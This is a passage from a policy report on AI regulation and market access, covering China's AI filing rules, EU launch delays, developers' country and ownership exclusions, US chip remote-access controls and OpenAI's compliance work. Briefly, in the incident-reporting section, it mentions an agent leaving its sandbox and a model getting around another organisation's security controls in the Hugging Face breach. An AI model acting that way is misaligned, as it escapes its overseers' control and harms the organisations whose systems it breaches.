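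The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, would create a federal framework and suspend for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December, and the next Congress begins on 3 January. As written, it would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and could block parts of AB 1 before California can use them.

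A federal law could replace the state laws without weakening developers' duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in the United States and abroad, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, so Congress could require this nationally. Both state laws already let officials accept a federal incident report instead of a state one if the federal standard is at least as strict. But if Congress suspended the state laws and put little in their place, developers would no longer have any binding duty in the United States to publish frameworks or report catastrophic incidents. Those selling in Europe would still have to report incidents to the AI Office.

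## Why a model is available in some countries and not in others

A developer can avoid a country's rules by not selling there, and several have held products back from Europe for that reason. In other countries, the developer has no choice about whether its model is available. A model can be missing from a country for four reasons, and who could change that depends on the reason.

| Why the model is missing | Example | Who could change it |
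|---|---|---|
| The country's government has to approve the service | Apple Intelligence in mainland China | Chinese regulators |
| The developer's own government forbids the export | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | The US Commerce Department |
| The developer thinks local law makes a launch too risky | Siri AI on iPhones in the European Union | Apple or the European Commission |
| The developer excludes the country as a security risk | Claude in China | Anthropic |

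A model can be unavailable in a country for more than one reason. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, which has spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. If OpenAI decided to offer it there, it would still need Chinese approval.

Apple's decisions about where to offer AI features are easier to trace than most, because it sells the same phones almost everywhere and has explained publicly why some of those features are missing in Europe. It is not, however, a leading developer of frontier models.

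### How China approves an AI service

In mainland China, many AI services need official clearance before the public can use them. The rules date from August 2023 and apply to generative AI offered to the public. A company doesn't have to file a model it builds only for its own staff or only for customers abroad.

In China, providers have to file if their service has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. The test is vague, but a chatbot that answers the public's questions on any subject will usually meet it.

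In China, a company that offers a service using its own model needs a full filing. If an app only calls a model that someone else has already filed, its maker registers the app with the local office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

For a full filing, the company files its algorithms with the central administration and its generative AI service with the provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Some providers must also verify their users' identities, for instance by phone number or ID card, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

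The company tests the service itself or hires a testing organisation, and submits the results. China's cybersecurity standards committee set the pass marks in February 2024 in the technical document TC260-003, which later became the basis for a national standard. The document lists 31 risks, most of them about content. They include calls to overthrow the government, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

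| What the company checks | Pass mark in TC260-003 |
|---|---|
| At least 4,000 samples of training data, read by people | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to at least 1,000 test questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | No more than 5% refused |

A service can therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. A chatbot that refuses every sensitive question would fail the last requirement. Claude Fable 5, as first launched, would have failed a test that applied the same 5% limit to biology questions.

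These tests measure the content of a chatbot's answers. They would reveal little about whether a model can break into a browser or work around an access barrier, the abilities and behaviour that delayed OpenAI's models. A Chinese filing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in the sense of OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework.

The number of approvals is growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the number of services added that year. The 2024 figures below are those totals minus the 2025 additions.

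| Date | Services filed | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

China approved 497 generative AI services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 it approved in all of 2025, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Most are far less capable than frontier models, and some run on a phone. The totals leave out rejected and abandoned applications, so they can't show how hard it is to get approval.

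Filing has become faster, at least in Beijing, where officials said in February that it took two months on average, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By comparison, the voluntary American review lasts at most 30 days.

Once a service is live, it must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number. Regulators also look for services that break the rules. In July 2026 they announced that the first stage of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products (Merits & Tree, *人工智能月刊*, 2026).

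China may soon regulate models much earlier in their development. In November 2026 officials announced legislation that would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards that run from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) says the plans respond partly to fears that AI could escape human control, and that the reports give no timetable. Unlike the filing system, the development standards could apply to a model before its public release. But officials have not said whether a developer would have to pass a test of dangerous abilities, so it is too early to compare the plans with OpenAI's thresholds or the European Code.

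### What the approval system does to foreign and Chinese companies

TC260-003 directed companies building on another developer's model to choose one that had been filed. That makes it hard to launch a Chinese app that runs on Claude or GPT-6, even if the American developer were willing to supply the model. A foreign company that wants to offer AI features in China therefore has a strong reason to use a Chinese model.

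Apple did this with Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers. In July, Tate (2026) wrote in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* that Apple would reportedly work with Baidu and Alibaba. Alibaba's models were cleared for use in the product in October, but mainland users still didn't have Apple Intelligence, nearly two years after its launch elsewhere (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*). Apple's Tim Cook confirmed the approval the next day during a visit to Shanghai (China Daily, 2026, *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai*).

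The three-month gap between the July report and the October clearance suggests that a product with several suppliers may need more than one approval. Apple may also have needed time to prepare the software, so regulators may not have caused the whole delay.

Chinese developers benefit because ChatGPT and Claude are not available in China, but they have to pass tests that their American rivals avoid by not offering their models there. Local registration also helps developers whose models are already on the list, because other companies can build on those models without filing their own. The filing rules matter much less abroad, because a Chinese company can publish a model's weights worldwide without waiting for a chatbot to be approved at home.

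### Why some products reach the European Union late

When companies have given a specific reason for not offering a product in Europe, they have usually cited competition or privacy law, although people often blame the AI Act.

Apple announced in June 2026 that Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, would not come to European iPhones and iPads with that year's software update. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple attributed the delay to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest technology platforms. The DMA requires Apple to let rivals' services work with its phones' features as effectively as its own services do, so a rival assistant might get the same access to a user's messages and apps as Siri. Apple argued that this would be unsafe, and said that regulators had accepted none of its proposals over several months.

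Apple still offered Siri AI to Europeans on Macs and Vision headsets. The EU has designated Apple's phone and tablet software under the DMA, but not its Mac or headset software. The AI Act and European privacy law apply to Macs as much as to iPhones, so this is good evidence that the DMA was the obstacle, rather than those laws.

Under the law, Apple could still have launched Siri AI by opening it to rivals. Apple also has an interest in making the DMA unpopular, having called for its repeal in 2025. *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that critics see the delay as a deliberate way to put pressure on Brussels. Apple could be right about the security risk and also welcome customers' complaints to the Commission.

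Apple gave no date for launching Apple Intelligence in Europe (Stan, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026). By 5 October the talks had stalled and data protection was still in dispute, according to Heute's *Apple-KI* (2026).

The earlier delay ended without any change to the law. In June 2024 Apple said the DMA would keep Apple Intelligence off European iPhones that year. Apple Intelligence reached them in spring 2025, about five months after its American launch. Apple's warnings about the DMA can therefore mean a delay of months, though the dispute over Siri AI may be harder to settle.

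Privacy law delayed the launch of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, in Europe. In June 2024 the Irish data protection regulator asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta replied that without those posts it could offer only a second-rate product, and postponed the launch. It released Meta AI in Europe in March 2025, with only text chat and a model that it had not trained on European users' data. Two months later, after regulators had clarified their position, Meta began training on European adults' public posts and let people object.

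Meta's terms for Llama 4, an open-weight model family released in April 2025, don't let companies based in the EU, or people living there, use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta had adopted this policy for an earlier Llama model in 2024, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Axios reported at the time that the problem was privacy law and the use of Europeans' data in training, rather than the AI Act. Once someone in the EU has downloaded a copy, Meta can rely only on its terms to restrict how they use it.

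A regulator can also act after a service has launched. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Its app had disappeared from Italian app stores before the order.

The AI Act is a poor explanation for most of these cases, because its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after Apple Intelligence and Meta AI had reached Europe. It could delay releases in future, now that the Commission can enforce it. A company might also hold back a model because of the Act and say nothing, so the public cases probably understate its effect.

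### Which countries and owners developers exclude

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of countries where people may use their models, and neither list includes China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) gives legal, regulatory and security risks as the reasons for Anthropic's exclusions.

In September 2025 Anthropic also began restricting access based on who owns a customer. Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. It also feared that they would use distillation to improve competing models.

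Anthropic now bars an organisation from using Claude if companies from unsupported regions own more than 50% of it, directly or indirectly. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, that firm can't use Claude, even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore. A 40% stake is below the threshold. But the 50% test is part of a wider ban on organisations under the control of such regions, so the firm might still be barred if the 40% owner has a decisive say over it.

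An executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule would reduce Anthropic's revenue by low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). OpenAI already kept its products out of China, so the new part was the ownership test, although Semafor describes the move as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China.

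The Commerce Department's June 2026 order restricted access by nationality rather than company ownership. A Chinese engineer at a French company could use Claude under Anthropic's ownership rule but could not have used Fable 5 under the order.

Location is the easiest of the three to check. A developer can look at the user's internet address, the country code of their phone number and the country that issued their bank card, but none of these is conclusive. RTÉ reports that some people in China use ChatGPT and Claude through virtual private networks, which make a connection appear to come from another country.

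Ownership is harder to check than location, because an internet address doesn't show who owns a company. The developer has to rely on registration documents and what the customer declares. This is practical when a bank signs a large contract, but much less so when a small firm opens an account with a credit card. A parent company can also conceal its ownership by using an intermediary in a country where company ownership records are not public.

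Resellers are another problem, because the developer may see only the reseller rather than the people using the model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, partly through services that resell access. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, so a single one could look like an ordinary busy customer. To catch such a campaign, a developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are behaving alike.

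Country lists and ownership rules are therefore better at stopping companies that obey contracts than companies willing to break them. Safeguards against distillation target companies willing to break contracts, and they seem to have had some effect. The Chinese developer Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the source is right, Z.AI had been counting on answers from models it was not supposed to use.

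### The American rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese developers also need advanced chips, both to train a model and to run it for customers. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that the licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). A Chinese company could still rent computing power from someone else's data centre in a country such as Malaysia.

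A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts that too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. As under Anthropic's ownership rule, a customer with an address elsewhere isn't exempt, because the test is where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

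"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, an older but still powerful chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its total is about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

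That is very little computing power for a frontier developer. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would take about a year to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, the threshold for California's and New York's laws.

A Chinese developer could try to rent a little computing power in many places, but the rule counts data centres together if they are linked to share work. Unlinked centres count separately, but training one large model across them is difficult. They would be more useful for running a finished model, since different centres can answer different customers. The rule may therefore limit the training of models more than their use.

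Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they risk losing future supplies of chips. The Bureau will judge applications case by case. It considers the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts less dangerous, and exempted them.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk that they will reach the wrong users. American companies operating there are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. The Business Times mentions a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The rule is meant to catch such arrangements, but that depends on the data centre's owner finding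 out who is behind a customer.

The Bureau tightened its control of the hardware but formally removed an export category for the weights of advanced AI models. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, and nobody had enforced it. The removal came five months after Commerce used export controls to force two models offline.

The Business Times reports that Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027. These predictions come from unnamed sources, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to exaggerate the damage. Z.AI has partly worked around the shortage with GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times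 its size.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes the chip rule and the action against distillation as a combined threat to methods Chinese developers have long relied on. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to hurt in the short term but to give Beijing another reason to develop its own chips faster.

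A slowdown would also delay Chinese open-weight models. That would lengthen cyber defenders' head start, but people in countries that American developers don't serve would wait longer for a strong model they can run without anyone's permission.

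## How compliance changes the product

When a company launches a model, the law can change what customers get. Lawyers interpret the legal text, and engineers build what it requires, such as an age classifier, a tag inside an image file or an alarm. OpenAI described much of this process on 28 May 2026 in its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's safety practices meet the law in California and the European Union.

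### One document for two legal systems

OpenAI uses the same document in California and Europe. It serves as the company's official safety framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework required by the Code of Practice. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the Code, so European officials have a company in the EU to deal with.

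The new document doesn't replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

| | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
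| Areas of risk | Cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attacks; AI that improves itself |
| Levels | Three tiers for most areas, none yet for manipulation | High and Critical |
| Models covered | Those that the two sets of rules cover, mainly once released | Does not depend on the computing thresholds in any law |
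| If the risk is too high | No release until further safeguards reduce it | Safeguards before release at High; at Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards |

The lower figures for severe harm in OpenAI's text follow California's law, except that California also counts serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody could therefore qualify under the law without reaching OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths. OpenAI could still treat such an attack as severe, because it gives its figures only as examples.

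The new document's financial threshold for severe harm is at least a hundred times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy. The lower threshold probably doesn't bring in much less capable models, because OpenAI's descriptions of dangerous abilities hardly change. For cyber attacks, Tier 3 has almost the same wording as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 2 closely follows High. OpenAI can therefore use the same tests for both documents. The Preparedness Framework is stricter in one respect, because only it requires a halt to development.

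OpenAI dropped manipulation from its own list of critical risks in 2025, as Goldman and Kahn reported, but the legal document covers it because the European Code includes it. The law now requires OpenAI to address influence operations and election interference, but it hasn't added a test that could delay a launch. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand.

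### Four duties and what engineers build

| Duty | Where it comes from | What OpenAI builds or does | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | California and the EU | Written justifications, model reports and a public log of changes | Regulators and auditors |
| Reporting incidents | California, the EU and, from January 2027, New York | Monitoring and an incident response plan | Regulators, and organisations that a model harms |
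| Labelling AI-generated content | The EU | Machine-readable marks in the output | People who publish or view the content |
| Checking ages | US state laws on adult material, and a California bill on companion chatbots | Age prediction, with a selfie or identity check for appeals | Teenagers, and adults whom the system takes for teenagers |

Record-keeping changes the product least. OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement. If further training makes the model much more capable, for instance, staff must reassess it and update the report. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if a model's abilities have not materially changed, if a stronger model is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer under the Code. This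 review is likely to require few updates because OpenAI launches models often. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

Under California's law, a large developer that redacts part of a document it has to publish must also keep the full text for five years. The main cost of meeting these requirements is probably staff time, and most users will never see the result.

Incident reporting is harder because the deadline can arrive while staff are still working out what happened. Under its response plan, OpenAI collects warnings from automated monitors, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff decide whether an event is a safety incident and how severe it is, using broader definitions than the law's, and then check whether they have to report it. This order is sensible because an engineer needs much less time to tell that an agent has left its sandbox than a lawyer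 needs to tell whether the escape "materially increased" catastrophic risk. But OpenAI bases the report on its investigation and repairs, and New York's 72-hour deadline could pass before either is finished.

Monitoring also takes computing power, but OpenAI wanted its new system for its own safety reasons, so not all of the 20% overhead counts as compliance.

The Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold, so better monitoring would not have made a report mandatory. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs backs a duty to notify the victim. A developer would have to send prompt written notice if its model, during development or testing, got around another organisation's security controls and materially accessed, altered or destroyed that organisation's protected systems or confidential information. The rule would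 cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face even if nobody was hurt.

Adding labels to a product is easier than making them reliable. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports laws requiring AI tools to include signals such as those from C2PA, an industry coalition. A C2PA tool attaches to a file a signed record of where its content came from, and other software can check the signature.

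A screenshot creates a new file without that record. The record is therefore much more likely to be missing from AI-generated content than to appear on a real photograph, so its absence is little evidence of whether an image is genuine. Text is even harder to label, because people can copy the words without the record. OpenAI's proposal covers only audiovisual content, while the European duty also covers text.

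Age checks change the product most. ChatGPT began predicting users' ages in January 2026, and OpenAI planned to add the feature in the EU a few weeks later because of regional requirements (Panzer, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, 2026). The system uses the topics people discuss, when and how often they use ChatGPT, and the age of their account. It can classify someone as a teenager even if they gave an adult's date of birth (IT之家, *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式*, 2026). An adult can appeal by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

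In August OpenAI began moving every user it identified as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). The following month OpenAI endorsed SB 1119, a California bill then awaiting the governor's decision. The bill would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits for companion chatbots, so the company had built much of the product before any such requirement took effect.

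Identifying a teenager doesn't guarantee that the protections work. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched. One tester posed as a 13-year-old on a new account linked to a parent and spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself. Other testers continued for up to an hour. Fowler, who worked on the test, reports that none of these conversations triggered an alert to the parent (*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, 2026).

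송 (2026) reports in *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다* that the teen version of ChatGPT blocked sexual role-play but rarely alerted parents, and that its protections against doing children's homework failed. OpenAI objected that the link to a parent's account takes several hours to become active. That could explain missed alerts on new accounts, and repeating the test a day later would show whether it does. The delay would still leave a family unprotected for the first few hours, when the parent may believe that the alerts are working. It also wouldn't explain the homework failure.

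### Why OpenAI shelved adult mode

Age prediction was also supposed to allow a more permissive product. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT starting in December, but it then postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026.

OpenAI's advisers on wellbeing and AI unanimously opposed the plan when the company briefed them in January. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would gain access. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead.

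The Journal also found that the age predictor had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* puts the number of teenagers using ChatGPT each week at around 100 million, so that rate would mean about 12 million mistakes. OpenAI replied that its predictor met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. The Next Web (2026) gives an error rate of about 10% from internal tests but applies it to all users, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

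OpenAI could have caught more minors by making its age predictor quicker to classify users as minors, but this would also have misclassified more adults. A January news report carried by LexisNexis puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, of whom roughly 700 million would be adults. Each additional 1% of adults misclassified as teenagers would require about 7 million more people to send a selfie or an identity document to get full access.

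The same error rate in predicting age matters more in adult mode than in ordinary ChatGPT. If the predictor mistakes a teenager for an adult in ordinary ChatGPT, he gets the standard version, which he would have got without the predictor. In adult mode, the same mistake could give him sexual content that OpenAI had just made available. OpenAI could therefore reasonably launch the predictor in January and still consider it too weak for adult mode.

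Checking the identity of everyone who wanted erotic content would have avoided most of these errors, but it would also have put off many customers, since people may be reluctant to link their identity to such conversations. The Next Web reported that OpenAI planned to rely on prediction instead, although several American states had passed or proposed laws requiring age verification for adult material.

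On 26 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved its planned erotic chatbot indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed this and said it wanted long-term research into sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding what to do (The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026).

The predictor was a serious obstacle, but improving it probably wouldn't have saved the product by itself. NDTV, citing the Journal, attributes the earlier delay to competing priorities and internal caution as well as technical problems. OpenAI also had trouble training models to write erotic content after teaching them to avoid it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. Sriram reported for Reuters that employees and investors had objected and that the company wanted to concentrate on its core products. OpenAI cancelled its video generator,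 Sora, in the same week.

### One worldwide product or several regional ones

A company facing different rules can build one product that satisfies the strictest of them, or make separate versions. With a single product, it has less software to maintain and test, and it doesn't have to work out where each user is. But customers everywhere are then subject to a restriction that only some governments require.

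Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year, including $1 billion in a country that requires a particular feature, and the feature costs the company 0.5% of its revenue in every market where it is added. Adding the feature everywhere would cost $50 million a year, and adding it only in that country would cost $5 million. A separate version for that country is cheaper if maintaining it costs less than the $45 million difference. If the feature costs only 0.05% of revenue, the difference shrinks to $4.5 million, and a single worldwide product is more likely to be cheaper.

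ChatGPT for Teens is close to the worldwide approach, since OpenAI applies it to every minor it can detect, whether or not local law requires it. Parents in places without such laws would probably welcome the same protections. For a separate California version, OpenAI would have to identify users' locations as well as their ages, and each check would add errors.

Italy's competition and consumer protection authority accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot can hallucinate, or produce false information. After months of negotiation, DeepSeek agreed to launch a version for Italy, its first country-specific chatbot, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026).

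In April, Italy's antitrust authority accepted binding commitments from the French developer Mistral, the Turkish company behind the chatbot Nova AI, and DeepSeek (Reuters' *Italy closes antitrust probes into AI firms after commitments on ‘hallucination’ risks*, 2026). The companies had 120 days to comply before facing possible fines, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

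A warning is easy to display, so DeepSeek could have shown the same one everywhere. A national version may have appealed to the company because it limits the commitments to Italy. DeepSeek also agreed to address the hallucinations themselves, which takes much more work than adding a warning.

OpenAI is trying to reduce the number of different rules it has to follow. It proposed a federal law based on those in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", and the Institute for Security and Technology discusses it under that name. Once a comprehensive federal law exists, OpenAI wants it to override state laws on the same frontier risks. Developers would no longer face dozens of different laws, but states could not set stricter standards for those risks.

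### What passes to businesses that build on a model

A company that builds an app on another developer's model doesn't get all of that developer's compliance features. ChatGPT's age predictor, for example, uses the history of a person's ChatGPT account. A homework app that connects to an OpenAI model has its own accounts and may have no access to its customers' ChatGPT history. If the law requires the app to check ages, its maker has to build or buy a system to do it.

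Labels can get lost in a similar way. If the app resizes an AI-generated image and saves a new copy, it may remove the record OpenAI attached. The EU's AI Act also places some duties directly on the business using the system, such as disclosing that a published video is a deepfake.

The AI Act requires a developer to document its model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it. In California, a developer's transparency report must state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. These documents help a business choose a model, but they can't show how it will behave in a particular app, so the business still has to test its own product.

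OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require every organisation that offers AI models or apps to the public, including OpenAI's customers, to secure the systems it controls. This is reasonable, because a developer can't fix a customer's weak passwords. The requirement would also move some of the responsibility for an incident away from the developer.

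Documentation does little to protect customers if a developer withdraws a model. When Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, customers had no notice and waited 19 days to get it back. A business that promises its own customers 99.9% availability can be down for less than nine hours a year.

Such a business needs a second model ready, preferably from another developer, and has to test it in advance because it may respond differently to the same instructions. This adds a cost even in years when nothing goes wrong. A developer can also cut off a service without a government order, as OpenAI did when it abruptly cancelled Sora while refocusing its business.

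### Do compliance costs favour large developers?

Many compliance costs don't grow in proportion to a company's revenue. If writing frameworks, hiring auditors and running an incident team cost $5 million a year, that would be about 0.02% of OpenAI's annual revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate, but 5% for a company with revenue of $100 million.

OpenAI's framework shows the kind of staff that compliance involves. A safety advisory group, the heads of safety and preparedness, the security and compliance chiefs and the general counsel can propose changes to it. OpenAI also has outside security audits, an incident team on call around the clock and an Irish subsidiary whose board oversees the risks. A start-up could do some of this more simply, but it couldn't spread the cost over hundreds of millions of users.

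Lawmakers have removed much of this disadvantage for frontier models. The main duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in revenue, and the hypothetical $5 million cost would be 1% of that. Europe sets no minimum revenue, so a young company that trains a very large model could face most of the costs before it earns anything. OpenAI's Lehane argues that a federal law should also spare start-ups and small developers. OpenAI has an obvious interest in rules that resemble what it already does, but this proposal would help its smaller competitors.

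Large companies keep more of an advantage under consumer law, which often applies to companies of any size. Italy's investigation covered Nova AI's operator as well as DeepSeek and Mistral. A small company can buy identity checks from a supplier such as Persona, as OpenAI does, instead of developing its own. But it has far less data for predicting users' ages, so it may have to ask many more customers for a selfie or an identity document, and some of them will go to a competitor that doesn't ask.

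Small companies that build on frontier models rather than train them may be the most exposed to these costs. They avoid the cost of a safety framework, but they still need age checks, labels and a backup supplier. They also usually have to accept the standard contract, while large customers can negotiate for advance notice or special terms, as American banks did when they helped Anthropic design its new arrangement for storing data.
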